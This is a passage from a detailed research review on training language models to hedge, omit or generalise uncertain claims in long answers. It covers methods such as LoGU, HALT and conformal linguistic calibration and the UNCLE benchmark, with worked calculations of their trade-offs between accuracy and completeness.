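The baseline is approximate because it counts false claims in long answers, whereas hedge accuracy counts wrong replies to short follow-up questions. A model can get a fact wrong in a long answer and right in a short reply. Direct questions seem to be a little easier. In a later test by Yang and colleagues, Mistral-7B was correct 59% of the time when asked for single facts and 53% when asked for the same facts in a paragraph. If direct questions are easier, blind hedging would score slightly lower than the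 table shows.

A larger distortion probably works in the opposite direction. A model writing freely tends to mention what it knows, but a hedge can concern a detail it would never have included, such as a minor official's date of death. The model would fail direct questions about such details more than 14% of the time, so blind hedging on LongFact could score well above the table's figure. A program that hedged every date might also score well above a random one without using any information about what the model knows, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

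### What the raters preferred

Three computer science graduates rated Mistral's answers to 100 questions for helpfulness and fluency on a five-point scale. They compared the original answers, answers from the model when told to hedge, and answers from two LoGU models trained with α at 20% and 60%. They rated the 20% version the most helpful and slightly less fluent than the original. The 60% version scored noticeably lower on both helpfulness and fluency.

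The helpfulness result is weaker than it sounds. The raters saw each answer with its correct, incorrect and uncertain claims highlighted, which ordinary readers don't, and were told to judge it by the proportions of the three. They were also told that uncertainty is generally better than incorrect information on critical points. The raters agreed closely with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were applying a rule that already favoured replacing errors with hedges. Their dislike of the 60% version is more informative, because the rule gave them less reason to object to it.

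In a separate test of the hedging share α, using only the imitation round, raising α from 20% to 80% cut Mistral's precision on biographies from 54.5% to 47.0% but made almost no difference on LongFact. The formula for choosing hedges may explain the LongFact result. If all the errors in an average LongFact answer became hedges, they would make up only 14% of it, so a target of 20% already converts nearly all of them.

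### Learning from another model's mistakes

Kang and colleagues found that refusals help only if the training data pairs them with questions that the model being trained can't answer. Yang and colleagues ran a similar check by training Llama on data made from Mistral's answers.

After imitation alone, Llama's precision on biographies was 46.8%, lower than both the 58.5% it reached by learning from its own answers and the untrained model's 51.9%. Kang and colleagues' account predicts something like this. Mistral's correct claims stay in the examples as flat statements, and where Llama doesn't know those facts, imitating them teaches it to state things it has no basis for.

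After preference training, using Mistral's data instead of Llama's own did little damage. Precision was 69.2% on biographies, 82.7% on WildHallu and 89.9% on LongFact, between 1.6 and 3.3 points lower than with Llama's own data, and hedge accuracy was two to three points lower. Yang and colleagues reasonably take the consistent drop as evidence that a model should be trained on its own mistakes, but Mistral's data still gave most of the benefit. Either the two models lack many of the same facts, which is likely for obscure people, or much of what a model learns from LoGU is which kinds of detail any small model tends to get wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only knowledge of its own gaps would help a model on a subject where other kinds of detail tend to be wrong.

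### The one unfamiliar test

Unlike Bios, WildHallu and LongFact, *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) contributed no training examples, so it tests transfer. It contains 6,316 factual questions that have more than one right answer, such as who ruled France in 1830, when a revolution replaced the king. The model should write a short paragraph that covers each reading and explains how they relate. Human-written answers average 65 words.

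LoGU raised precision on ASQA from 71.3% to 84.3% for Mistral and from 77.9% to 87.3% for Llama, with little loss of correct claims. By the same calculation as before, Mistral's answers each had 2.4 fewer errors and about 1.6 fewer correct claims, while Llama's had 1.9 fewer errors and lost no correct claims. Telling Mistral to hedge, without training it, cut errors almost as much but halved the number of correct claims.

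The models also seem to have chosen sensibly which claims to hedge. Hedge accuracy was 68.9% for Mistral and 55.2% for Llama, where blind hedging would score about 29% and 22%. The models therefore closed 56% and 42% of the gap between blind and perfect hedging, roughly as much as on the collections they were trained on. If LoGU had taught them only the phrase "I am not sure", their hedge accuracy should have been much closer to that of blind hedging.

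So the behaviour carries over to a new kind of question. ASQA hardly tests whether it also carries over to new subjects, because its answers come from Wikipedia and the training data already covered LongFact's 38 topics and WildHallu's 20 categories, which include history, entertainment, medicine and finance. As with Band and colleagues' quiz questions, that variety makes the model more likely to learn a general signal of ignorance than a habit such as hedging dates.

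Later work on numerical confidence fits this reading. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on WildHallu alone, using their LoVeC method, which puts a confidence score after each sentence. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the truth of its sentences was 0.62 on WildHallu, 0.67 on biographies and 0.63 on a further set covering people, cities, films and companies. Again the training was broad enough to cover biographies.

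Yang and colleagues could also have used ASQA to check whether the hedged answers were complete, since it lists the short answers that each paragraph should contain. They report only precision, hedge accuracy and errors for it. An answer that named one ruler of France and left out the other would have perfect precision. No LoGU model was trained on biographies alone, so we can't tell from the results how such a model would hedge on other subjects.

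## One test across five fields

A model writing a biography chooses which facts to mention. Two models can therefore hedge about different facts, which makes their scores hard to compare. UNCLE, a test that Yang and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, specifies the facts in advance. It covers biographies, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and asks for every fact both on its own and as part of a paragraph.

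For the film *V for Vendetta*, the long question asks for a paragraph giving the running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Six short questions ask for the same details one at a time. The correct answers come from Wikidata. The researchers chose properties that many entries in a field share, then dropped those that made poor questions, such as IMDb numbers. This produced 3,932 long questions on 1,066 subjects, and more than 20,000 short ones.

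### Ten facts and five measures

UNCLE counts a fact as known if at least one of five sampled answers to the short question is right. The model then answers the short and long questions, and GPT-4o marks each fact as correct, wrong or hedged. Suppose a long question asks for ten facts about Ilse Brandvik, and the model knows seven of them.

| | Correct | Wrong | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
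| Known | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Unknown | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Five measures follow from this table.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | Correct ÷ all unhedged | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| Hedge accuracy | Hedges on unknown facts ÷ all hedges | 1/2 = 50% |
| Known facts stated correctly | Known and correct ÷ all known | 5/7 = 71% |
| Unknown facts hedged | Unknown and hedged ÷ all unknown | 1/3 = 33% |
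| Expression accuracy | (Known and correct + unknown and hedged) ÷ all facts | 6/10 = 60% |

Expression accuracy, the overall score, penalizes hedging a known fact as much as making a false statement about an unknown one. If the model hedged one more known fact and one more unknown fact, it would make one fewer true statement and one fewer false one, and would still score 60%.

For long answers, GPT-4o is also instructed to mark a fact wrong if the paragraph never mentions it. A biography that gave Brandvik's profession and country but omitted her birth year and university would have two facts marked wrong without stating anything false. UNCLE's precision therefore partly measures completeness, and it penalizes models that leave out doubtful claims.

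### Ten models that rarely hedged

Yang and colleagues told ten models to "express uncertainty for any aspect you are unsure about". No model hedged more than 6% of the facts it did not know when writing paragraphs, or more than 5.4% when asked for one fact at a time.

The table's last column shows the share of facts each model didn't know. The paper doesn't print these shares, but they can be calculated from the published scores because expression accuracy is an average of two of the other measures, weighted by the numbers of known and unknown facts. A model that hedged at random would have a hedge accuracy equal to this share.

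| Model | Unknown facts hedged, paragraph | Unknown facts hedged, single question | Hedge accuracy, paragraph | Share of facts unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 3.1% | 14% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 2.8% | 8% | 13–25% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.8% | 2.9% | 29% | 20–26% |
| Llama3-8B | 1.1% | 2.4% | 41% | 38% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.8% | 1.9% | 40% | 23% |
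| Mistral-7B | 2.2% | 3.5% | 47% | 42% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.9% | 5.4% | 37% | 27% |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.0% | 4.1% | 58% | 51% |
| Qwen2-72B | 2.8% | 4.8% | 44% | 32% |

For Claude and DeepSeek, the paragraph scores and the single-question scores imply different shares, so the table gives a range.

Most of these models rarely hedged, and they placed their hedges little better than at random. Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B did best, though Llama3-70B hedged on only about one fact in 200.

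The paper contradicts itself on how open and closed models compare. According to its introduction, open models hedge more accurately, but according to its discussion of the results, closed models do. The scores support the introduction, with hedge accuracy of 37% to 58% for the open models and 8% to 32% for the four it calls closed (including DeepSeek, although its weights are public). Part of the open models' lead comes from knowing less. Neither group clearly hedged more often.

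The paper also gives hedge accuracies of 3% to 7% for the four closed models on single questions, but these can't be right if its other scores are. GPT-4's hedge accuracy would mean that the known facts it hedged on made up about 9% of the total. But it answered 95.1% of its known facts correctly, so those it hedged on can make up at most about 4% of the total.

All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, and nobody seems to have published UNCLE results for newer ones. The best models probably no longer have such low rates on single questions. In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions, but that is weak evidence of whether it would hedge one doubtful detail in the middle of a paragraph.

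### What training gained and lost

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B in three ways. Long-answer training used the LoGU recipe. Short-answer training used quiz questions from TriviaQA, with a refusal as the preferred reply wherever the model was unreliable. The third method mixed the two, with 70% long answers. Each method used about 40,000 examples for imitation training and 20,000 for preference training, none of them from UNCLE.

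| Model and training | Unknown hedged, paragraph | Known correct, paragraph | Expression accuracy, paragraph | Unknown hedged, single | Known correct, single | Expression accuracy, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, none | 1.1% | 81.6% | 50.7% | 2.4% | 89.2% | 55.8% |
| Llama3-8B, short | 13.4% | 73.7% | 50.5% | 38.6% | 79.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama3-8B, mixed | 34.2% | 65.7% | 53.6% | 38.1% | 79.4% | 63.5% |
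| Llama3-8B, long | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.1% | 71.3% | 61.0% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 2.2% | 78.9% | 46.9% | 3.5% | 89.7% | 53.8% |
| Mistral-7B, short | 10.8% | 79.5% | 47.0% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 64.1% |
| Mistral-7B, mixed | 43.1% | 61.2% | 53.7% | 28.1% | 81.9% | 59.5% |
| Mistral-7B, long | 37.8% | 62.2% | 52.0% | 58.1% | 62.7% | 60.8% |

When the models wrote paragraphs, long-answer training made Llama hedge on far more of the facts it didn't know, but its overall score rose by only 0.4 points. Out of every 1,000 facts, it hedged on about 152 more that it didn't know and correctly stated about 148 fewer that it knew. Roughly 100 of those 148 became hedges, and the rest became errors or were missing from the paragraphs. Mistral hedged on about 149 more unknown facts but correctly stated only about 97 fewer known ones.

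The training did teach the models to hedge somewhat selectively. Before it, Llama hedged about 1% of both known and unknown facts. Afterwards it hedged 17% of known facts and 41% of unknown ones, and Mistral's rates were similar. Both models reached a hedge accuracy of 59.6%, about a third of the way from blind to perfect hedging. That is somewhat less than the 37% to 50% they covered on LoGU's own collections, though UNCLE has a stricter test for calling a fact unknown.

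Factual precision fell from 58.0% to 51.5% for Llama and rose only from 52.7% to 53.3% for Mistral, whereas the same recipe had raised precision on LoGU's biographies by about 20 and 27 points. Much of that earlier gain probably came from leaving out false claims, and UNCLE doesn't reward omissions.

With ten worked examples in the prompt, Llama reached an expression accuracy of 51.5% on paragraphs, about the same as with long-answer training. Mistral reached 63.6% on single questions, half a percentage point below short-answer training. But prompting was erratic. On single questions, the examples led Llama to hedge 86% of the facts it didn't know and correctly state only 23% of the facts it knew.

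### From paragraphs to single questions

Training on long answers raised expression accuracy on single questions by 9.2 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral, larger gains than on paragraphs. Training on short answers barely changed either model's expression accuracy on paragraphs. Yang and colleagues suggest that practice with several uncertain details at once prepares a model for the easier case of one.

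The wording of the examples may matter too. The short-answer data taught the models to say that a question was beyond their knowledge, which works as a complete reply but doesn't fit easily into a paragraph where only the birth year is in doubt. LoGU's phrases, such as "I am not sure when", work in both cases. The two kinds of training also used different subjects, so answer length may not explain the whole difference.

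Some of the published figures for short-answer training are doubtful. Mistral reportedly hedged 10.8% of unknown facts in paragraphs, but its expression accuracy of 47.0% implies a rate of about 1%, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. For Llama, the table implies that the short-trained model hedged about 11% of all facts in paragraphs, but a chart in the same paper shows 43.5%. If the chart is right, hedging carried over to paragraphs much better than the table indicates. The evidence for one-way transfer is therefore stronger for Mistral than for Llama.

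Studies of numerical confidence give some support to both halves of the finding. Zhang and colleagues report that LoVeC, their method for long answers, also works well on short questions. But a change of format can prevent gains from transferring, even between short tasks. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compared rating confidence in one answer with choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to get right. Training on one task did not reliably improve performance on the other. Smaller improvements did carry over to medical and legal questions that were absent from training.

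Mixing the two kinds of data gave both models their best overall scores on paragraphs. But as the share of long answers in the mixture rose from 10% to 90%, Mistral's expression accuracy on single questions dropped by 7.8 points, while on paragraphs it rose and then fell.

### When one right answer in five counts as knowing

UNCLE's definition of "known" affects all of these results except factual precision. If a model has a chance q of answering a short question correctly on each attempt, the chance that the fact counts as known is

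1 − (1 − q)⁵.

A fact that the model gets right one time in ten counts as known 41% of the time, and a fact it gets right one time in five counts as known 67% of the time. Suppose a model correctly gives Brandvik's birth year as 1908 in one of five attempts and gives a different wrong year in each of the others. Writing "I am not sure when she was born" would be sensible, but UNCLE would mark that hedge as a mistake and would give the model a higher score for stating 1908 with no sign of doubt.

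The short-answer training used almost the opposite standard, teaching the model to refuse a quiz question unless it had answered correctly in all ten attempts. A model that learned this perfectly would refuse a question it answers correctly nine times in ten, but UNCLE would almost certainly count that fact as known. So some of the apparent damage to known facts comes from training a model on one standard and testing it on another.

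Some of the known facts that Llama and Mistral hedged after long-answer training must also have been ones they rarely got right. It's unclear how many, because Yang and colleagues don't break down the results by number of correct attempts. They acknowledge that more attempts would give a better estimate, and suggest adding a category for facts the model may know, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

UNCLE also wrongly counts lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that knows nothing about a film can still get its original language right by answering "English".

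A model may get a fact wrong in a paragraph even when it reliably gets that fact right on its own. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) put 3,000 questions to 16 small open models, including the newer Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They asked each question both on its own and in a group of five on the same topic. In the grouped answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The study did not measure hedging.

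The order of the questions could explain part of that decline, if the better-known facts tended to come first. But almost every model was more accurate on single questions, so a model may have good reason to hedge in a paragraph on a fact it would state when asked directly. UNCLE uses only the short questions to determine what a model knows, so it would penalise that hedge as well.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that errors cluster. Accuracy was 57% after four correct facts in a row and 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as momentum within an answer, but a topic on which the model is usually accurate would produce runs of correct facts even if no fact influenced the next.

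The reference answers also introduce errors. For *V for Vendetta*, the only distribution format listed is video on demand, so a model that answers "DVD" could be marked wrong and the fact classed as unknown. In a check of 100 samples, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's marking of long answers 95% of the time, but both compared the answers with the same Wikidata entries, so the check couldn't reveal gaps in those entries. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* avoids the problem by generating tasks that each have exactly one correct long answer, but these tasks are less like the factual questions people usually ask.

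### Five fields and one average

UNCLE could be used to test whether hedging learned on one subject works on another, since it contains the same kind of question about people, films and diseases. The published experiment doesn't test this. The long-answer training used LoGU's three collections and the short-answer training used general quiz questions, so none of the models learned to hedge from biographies alone.

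Yang and colleagues also give only averages over all five fields, and the fields are far from equal in size.

| Field | Subjects | Long questions | Share of long questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 319 | 1,275 | 32% |
| Companies | 264 | 896 | 23% |
| Films | 236 | 754 | 19% |
| Astronomical objects | 171 | 642 | 16% |
| Diseases | 76 | 365 | 9% |

An average like this can hide a complete failure in a small field. If each field's share of the unknown facts matches its share of the questions, Llama could have reached 40.7% by hedging on about 41% of unknown facts in every field, or by hedging on 45% in the four larger fields and none on diseases.

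## Leaving doubtful claims out or making them less specific

LoGU was meant to teach hedging, but its training examples for biographies omitted far more claims than they hedged. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2025) teach omission deliberately by training a model to write only what it can get right and to stop when it can't continue. Jiang and colleagues' Conformal Linguistic Calibration instead replaces a precise claim with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true.

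### Where to cut an answer

Before fine-tuning a model, HALT shows it four example questions with answers and has it draft an answer to a new question. A larger model, Llama3-405B, checks the draft against a correct answer or, for biographies, against the person's Wikipedia article. HALT treats errors differently depending on the subject.

Most claims in a biography don't depend on each other. If a draft gets Ilse Brandvik's birth year wrong, its claim about her country can still be right. HALT treats such claims as independent, so it deletes the wrong ones and keeps the rest. The training answer becomes "Ilse Brandvik was a botanist. She came from Norway", which doesn't show that anything was removed. The answer becomes "Unsure from here" only if the draft has no correct claims.

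Steps in a calculation depend on earlier steps. One question in the training data asks what fraction of a rectangle is filled by a triangle with the same base of 8 and height of 5. Suppose a draft correctly gives the triangle's area as 20 but gives the rectangle's as 45 instead of 40. The fraction will then be wrong even if the division is right. For mathematics, code and medical explanations, HALT therefore keeps the steps before the first error and replaces everything from there on with "Unsure from here".

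Some claims in biographies depend on others. For example, "She taught there for ten years" is unclear if the university's name has been removed. Goren and colleagues looked for such links among 619 claims from ten biographies and found 114. When they removed doubtful claims or made them vaguer, only four of these links left a claim that readers couldn't properly interpret, so treating the claims in a biography as independent does little harm.

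When filtering reasoning, HALT's rule can discard good steps that didn't depend on the error. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a filter that tracks which steps depend on others. The filter reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims.

### How the choice of draft sets caution

The model writes five drafts for each question, and HALT ranks them by the share of claims or steps that are correct. HALT then builds the training answer from one of these drafts. If the draft is less accurate, less text remains after the errors are removed, so the model learns to write less.

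For Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, the most cautious setting kept only the date of his death, 11 December 493. The middle setting also kept the claims that he was a Christian saint and was born around 409. The least cautious setting added that the Eastern Orthodox Church commemorates him on 11 December.

Franzmeyer and colleagues say these settings use the third-best, second-best and best drafts, but their formula, read literally, picks the draft one rank lower each time. They avoided the two worst drafts because training on them could bring both completeness and precision close to zero.

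Ranking whole drafts is a rough way to find out what a model knows. The training answer includes any lucky guesses in the chosen draft and leaves out any facts that draft missed, even ones that the other four drafts all got right.

### What the cautious model gained and lost

The tests covered biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and programming problems. For the main result, the researchers trained one Llama3-70B model on all four subjects at the most cautious setting. On average, 87% of the claims and steps it wrote were correct, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. Its completeness averaged 25%.

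The paper's abstract gives 53% instead, but this is a share of the completeness that standard fine-tuning achieved. If 25% is 53% of the standard figure, the standard figure is about 47%. (The introduction mentions "51% completeness", which is probably a relative figure too.)

These numbers imply roughly that, for every 100 correct claims or steps that full answers needed, the standard model supplied about 47, along with 45 wrong ones. The HALT model supplied 25, along with about four wrong ones. It avoided about 41 errors but lost 22 correct claims or steps, which is worthwhile unless a correct claim or step does about twice as much good as an error does harm. The calculation treats averages over four subjects as if they came from one, so the real balance will differ between subjects.

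Franzmeyer and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision P and completeness C into one score:

F1 = 2PC/(P + C).

The next table gives F1 for Llama3-70B models trained on one subject at a time. The last column treats only the correct claims in the model's own draft as the ones to include, so it doesn't penalise a model for omitting facts it didn't know.

| Subject | Correct share of the model's drafts | F1, standard → HALT | F1 against what the model could produce, standard → HALT |
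|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 31% | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.35 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 54% | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.75 → 0.87 |
| Medicine | 84% | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.87 → 0.88 |
| Code | 59% | 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.71 → 0.83 |

Measured against full answers, HALT clearly helped only on biographies, where the drafts were worst. A control model trained on answers randomly trimmed to about HALT's length scored 0.12 on biographies, so HALT's gain there came from choosing what to cut. In medicine the control scored 0.82, slightly better than HALT. The cautious combined model would do worse than the standard one on this measure, with an F1 of about 0.39 (calculated from its average precision and completeness) against 0.49.

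The weaker models gained less on biographies. Llama3-8B rose from 0.23 to 0.28, but Mistral-7B fell from 0.14 to 0.13 and Gemma2-9B from 0.15 to 0.09. Only about 6% of the claims in Mistral's and Gemma's drafts were correct, or roughly 0.6 per biography, so many of their training examples must have consisted only of "Unsure from here".

In a separate comparison, a language model judged answers from Llama3-70B with and without HALT training, at the middle setting. HALT won 66% of the decided comparisons on biographies but only 42% on code and 45% on mathematics and medicine. Leaving out a few facts does less harm to a biography than stopping halfway does to a program, which then doesn't run.

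Every subject in these tests also appeared in the training data. The combined model shows that one model can learn to hold back across very different tasks, but the tests don't show whether it would do so on subjects it wasn't trained on.

### When nothing is left

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tested much stronger models in systems that search for documents before answering, then delete doubtful claims. The threshold for deleting a claim is set using questions with known answers, with the aim that a chosen share of answers will be fully supported.

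On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported without the filter. With a target of 95%, only 17% of answers still contained anything after filtering, and 89% of those were fully supported. Out of 100 questions, the filter therefore reduced the number of fully supported answers from 65 to about 15, and the number of faulty ones from 35 to about 2.

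If empty answers counted as fully supported, the filtered system would score about 98%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) criticises factuality scores for rewarding empty answers and generic statements that don't answer the question. It proposes reporting how many answers are non-empty and how many contain enough information to answer the question.

### Marking the doubtful part instead

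Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried a version of HALT that keeps the whole response but marks the first wrong step and everything after it as "Uncertain". A programmer then gets a complete draft and knows where to start checking.

They trained Llama3-70B this way on mathematics, medicine and code. The answers were about as precise as those from ordinary HALT when the marked parts were removed, and about as complete as those from standard fine-tuning when they were kept. Marking these parts instead of deleting them lets readers choose whether to ignore them or try to repair them.

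They left out biographies because a model could add uncertain statements about a person indefinitely. LoGU handled the same problem by limiting hedges to a set share of the claims, so a marked version for biographies seems feasible.

### From a day to a decade

A person who can't remember the date of a battle may still know the century. Jiang and colleagues get similarly broad answers from a model by looking at the spread of its guesses.

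One method samples 100 answers to the same question from Llama3-8B, and another language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. Starting with the most common answer, the method adds the others in steps, most similar first, to form larger sets. For the date of Brexit, if "2020" is the most common answer, "2019" joins before "2016" even if "2016" is more frequent, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together. For each set, GPT-4o then writes a statement that fits the answers inside it and excludes those outside.

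Suppose 100 guesses at Ilse Brandvik's date of birth produced these statements. She was born in 1908.

| Statement | Guesses it covers | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born on 4 March 1911 | 9 | No |
| She was born in 1911 | 31 | No |
| She was born between 1905 and 1914 | 72 | Yes |
| She was born in the twentieth century | 97 | Yes |

A developer sets the minimum number of guesses a statement must cover, and the model gives the most precise statement that covers at least that many. At a setting of 60, the model would give the ten-year range. If 95 of the 100 guesses had agreed on one day, the model would have kept the exact date at the same setting.

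GPT-4o tended to leave out guesses it could identify as wrong, which would make a statement too narrow. The prompt therefore presents the guesses as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. A manual check of about 50 statements found that they covered 91% of the guesses they should have, and that 81% of the guesses they covered were correctly included.

### What the guarantee promises

A model's guesses can agree and still be wrong, so Jiang and colleagues use questions with known answers to choose the setting, following a procedure called Learn-Then-Test.

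They split the questions in half and measure each setting's error rate on one half. A setting passes only if its error rate is too low to be plausible luck. Suppose the limit is 55%, and a setting of 60 produces 1,100 errors on 2,163 questions, or 51%. If the true rate were 55% or more, the chance of so few errors would be below one in a thousand, so the setting passes. The result is a promise of the form

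P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where ε is the limit on errors and α is the accepted risk that the calibration questions were misleading.

The guarantee applies to the average over many similar questions, so any single statement may still be false. The guaranteed accuracy can also be low. On SimpleQA, Jiang and colleagues tested error limits from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest guaranteed only 45% accuracy. Nor does the guarantee require true answers to be useful. Their grading instructions accept "Somebody wrote it" as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*.

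New questions also have to resemble the calibration questions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* reports that filters based on this kind of guarantee became unreliable when the questions changed or when irrelevant passages appeared among the documents. Goren and colleagues, however, used a related procedure to choose thresholds on LongFact, and error rates still roughly matched the targets when they applied those thresholds to biographies.

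### Vaguer answers in practice

On the other half of the SimpleQA questions, accuracy stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, which suggests that the method didn't just make answers too vague to be wrong. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kyiv, which was wrong. The less specific answer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong. Removing "central or eastern" made it correct.

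At its vaguer settings, Llama3-8B was right more often than GPT-4o, a much stronger model that scores 38.2% on SimpleQA. But GPT-4o had to give the exact answer, so we can infer little from this about which model would be more useful to someone looking for Litman's birthplace.

Jiang and colleagues also compared vagueness with refusal on SimpleQA and found a large advantage for vagueness. They matched the two by percentage, for example comparing refusal on 80% of questions with statements vague enough to cover 80% of the model's guesses. The test shows that a model that is unsure of nearly everything can gain much more accuracy by being vague than by giving only its most confident answers. It doesn't show which method keeps more information, because the two percentages measure different things.

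Simply prompting the model to make a claim less specific worked poorly, because the model often used words as vague as "someone" and removed more detail than necessary.

Sampling 100 answers for every claim takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained Llama3-8B to do the rewriting in one step. The training data came from 3,770 rewritten answers to SimpleQA and Natural Questions, and the test used claims from biographies. Precision rose with the confidence level required in the prompt, starting from "would guess". Like Band and colleagues' model, this one transferred from general questions to biographies.

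The rewritten claims vary in quality. The model did not change the founding date of the United States at any level tested. In "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994", it changed the date to "in the year 1994" at the middle level, which is what a reader would want. At the next level, it changed the date to "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is meaningless.

Some rewrites turn the model's ignorance into a new claim about the world. A precise date of birth for the actor Tim Whitnall eventually became "there is no available information about Tim Whitnall's birthdate". The model's ignorance is no evidence that the date is unavailable, and a reader who believed the new claim would stop looking for it.

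### Vagueness against deletion

Goren and colleagues compared making doubtful claims vaguer with deleting them, on five models including GPT-5.2. Each model split its answer into claims and rated its confidence in each one. For each doubtful claim, it wrote a series of vaguer versions and kept the most specific one that passed a confidence threshold. In an answer about the 1967 outbreak of Marburg virus, monkeys "imported from Uganda" became monkeys "imported from Africa", and a fatality rate of "at least 20%" became "double-digit".

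The researchers varied the threshold and plotted the error rate against the share of the original information that remained. A smaller area under this curve means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Making doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them cut the area by 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact, averaged over the models. For GPT-5.2, the reductions were 36% and 11%.

Models did worse when they had to choose the level of detail while writing than when they used the claim-by-claim method. With the same amount of information retained, their error rates were about 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact.

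Being more accurate didn't always make an answer more useful. Language-model judges compared 100 of the vaguer answers with the originals, without knowing which was which. They preferred the vaguer answer 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2, however, they preferred the original in 12 of 20 cases and the vaguer answer in only three. Its originals often contained no more errors than the vaguer versions, so removing detail often didn't make them more accurate. Making claims vaguer may therefore be less useful for newer models, which have fewer errors to remove. The test also left out answers with claims deleted, so only the information score shows an advantage over deletion.

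### What the reader can tell is missing

These methods also differ in whether readers know that the model withheld information. The table shows how each method could treat Brandvik's birth year.

| What the answer contains | What the reader can tell |
|---|---|
| Nothing about her birth | Nothing, unless they expected a date |
| "Unsure from here" | The model stopped, but perhaps not which facts it lacked |
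| "She was born between 1905 and 1914" | Roughly when she was born, but not why the answer is imprecise |
| "She was born in 1911", marked "Uncertain" | The model's guess and that it needs checking |
| "I am not sure when she was born" | Which fact to look up |

Leaving out doubtful claims works worst for readers who know little about the subject. Someone who asks about Daniel the Stylite and gets only the date of his death will probably suspect that something is missing, but a biography with eight correct facts and four missing ones looks complete. HALT's test prompt for biographies includes an instruction to write "Unsure from here" when the model can't continue, but the training answers contain that phrase only when every claim was wrong. The training therefore teaches the model to leave most gaps unmarked.

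The same marker is much more informative in a mathematical solution, because the reader can see the last correct step and continue from there. A biography has no fixed order, so if it stops after the subject's nationality, the reader can't tell whether the missing fact is a birth year, a university or a prize.

A ten-year range suggests doubt, because people tend to give an exact year if they know it. But a model may also write "early twentieth century" to keep an answer short, so the reader can't tell whether it was unsure of the year. Goren and colleagues recommend telling users in high-stakes settings when a system has made claims less specific. A single sentence could do this, such as "I am not sure of the exact year, but she was probably born between 1905 and 1914."

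## What biography training does to answers on plots and medicine

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, a study from July 2025, gives the most direct evidence of how training on biographies alone affects answers on other subjects. Most of the other experiments so far either trained models on several subjects at once or tested them on the subject they had learned. This study trained separate models on biographies, on the plots of books and films, and on medical terms, then tested them on all three subjects. The training teaches models to omit information or refuse to answer, and includes no examples of hedging.

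### Training on what the model believes

The training texts start as the model's own writing. Mistral-7B, for example, writes ten biographies of each of 7,207 people. Mistral then splits them into claims, a filter removes the doubtful ones, and a second model, Llama 3 8B, joins the rest into a paragraph. If the filter removes every claim, the training text becomes a refusal, which is either "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" plus the name or "I'm sorry, I'm unable to fulfill your request", depending on the subject. The other collections are smaller, with 2,257 titles and 500 medical terms.

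The researchers compared two filters. One checks each claim against a reference text from Wikipedia. The other is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activity in a middle layer of the network to estimate whether the claim is true. Each subject has its own probe. For biographies, they trained the probe on claims about 250 other people, labeled with the Wikipedia check, so this method still needs some reference texts.

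On biographies, Mistral's factual precision rose from 29.6% to 69.5% with the Wikipedia filter and to 76.6% with the probe, even though Wikipedia did not support about 14% of the claims that the probe let through. Training on the openings of real Wikipedia articles raised precision to only 54.9%. These results fit the fallback-answer account, in which training on true but unfamiliar claims teaches a model to make up facts.

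The trained model's biographies also became vaguer and shrank from 63 claims to about 10. Where the two filters disagreed, the probe tended to keep the less detailed claims. In a text about George Washington, the probe kept "His mother remarried" and dropped his birthplace, Popes Creek Landing, while the Wikipedia filter did the opposite. Two raters scored the detail in 100 of the trained model's biographies from 0 to 2, ignoring whether it was true. "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence" scored 0, and the average was 1.15 after leaving out 17 refusals.

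The trained model gives no warning of its remaining errors. Its biography of Nicolas Sarkozy correctly dates his presidency to 2007–2012, then gives 2002 as the year he won it.

### Precision on plots and medicine

The table shows factual precision for models trained with the probe filter. Each cell gives Mistral's result first, then that of Llama 2 7B.

| Trained on | Tested on biographies | Tested on plots | Tested on medicine |
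|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 29.6%, 31.6% | 13.6%, 47.4% | 34.6%, 33.2% |
| Biographies | 76.6%, 65.9% | 59.7%, 53.2% | 53.6%, 49.2% |
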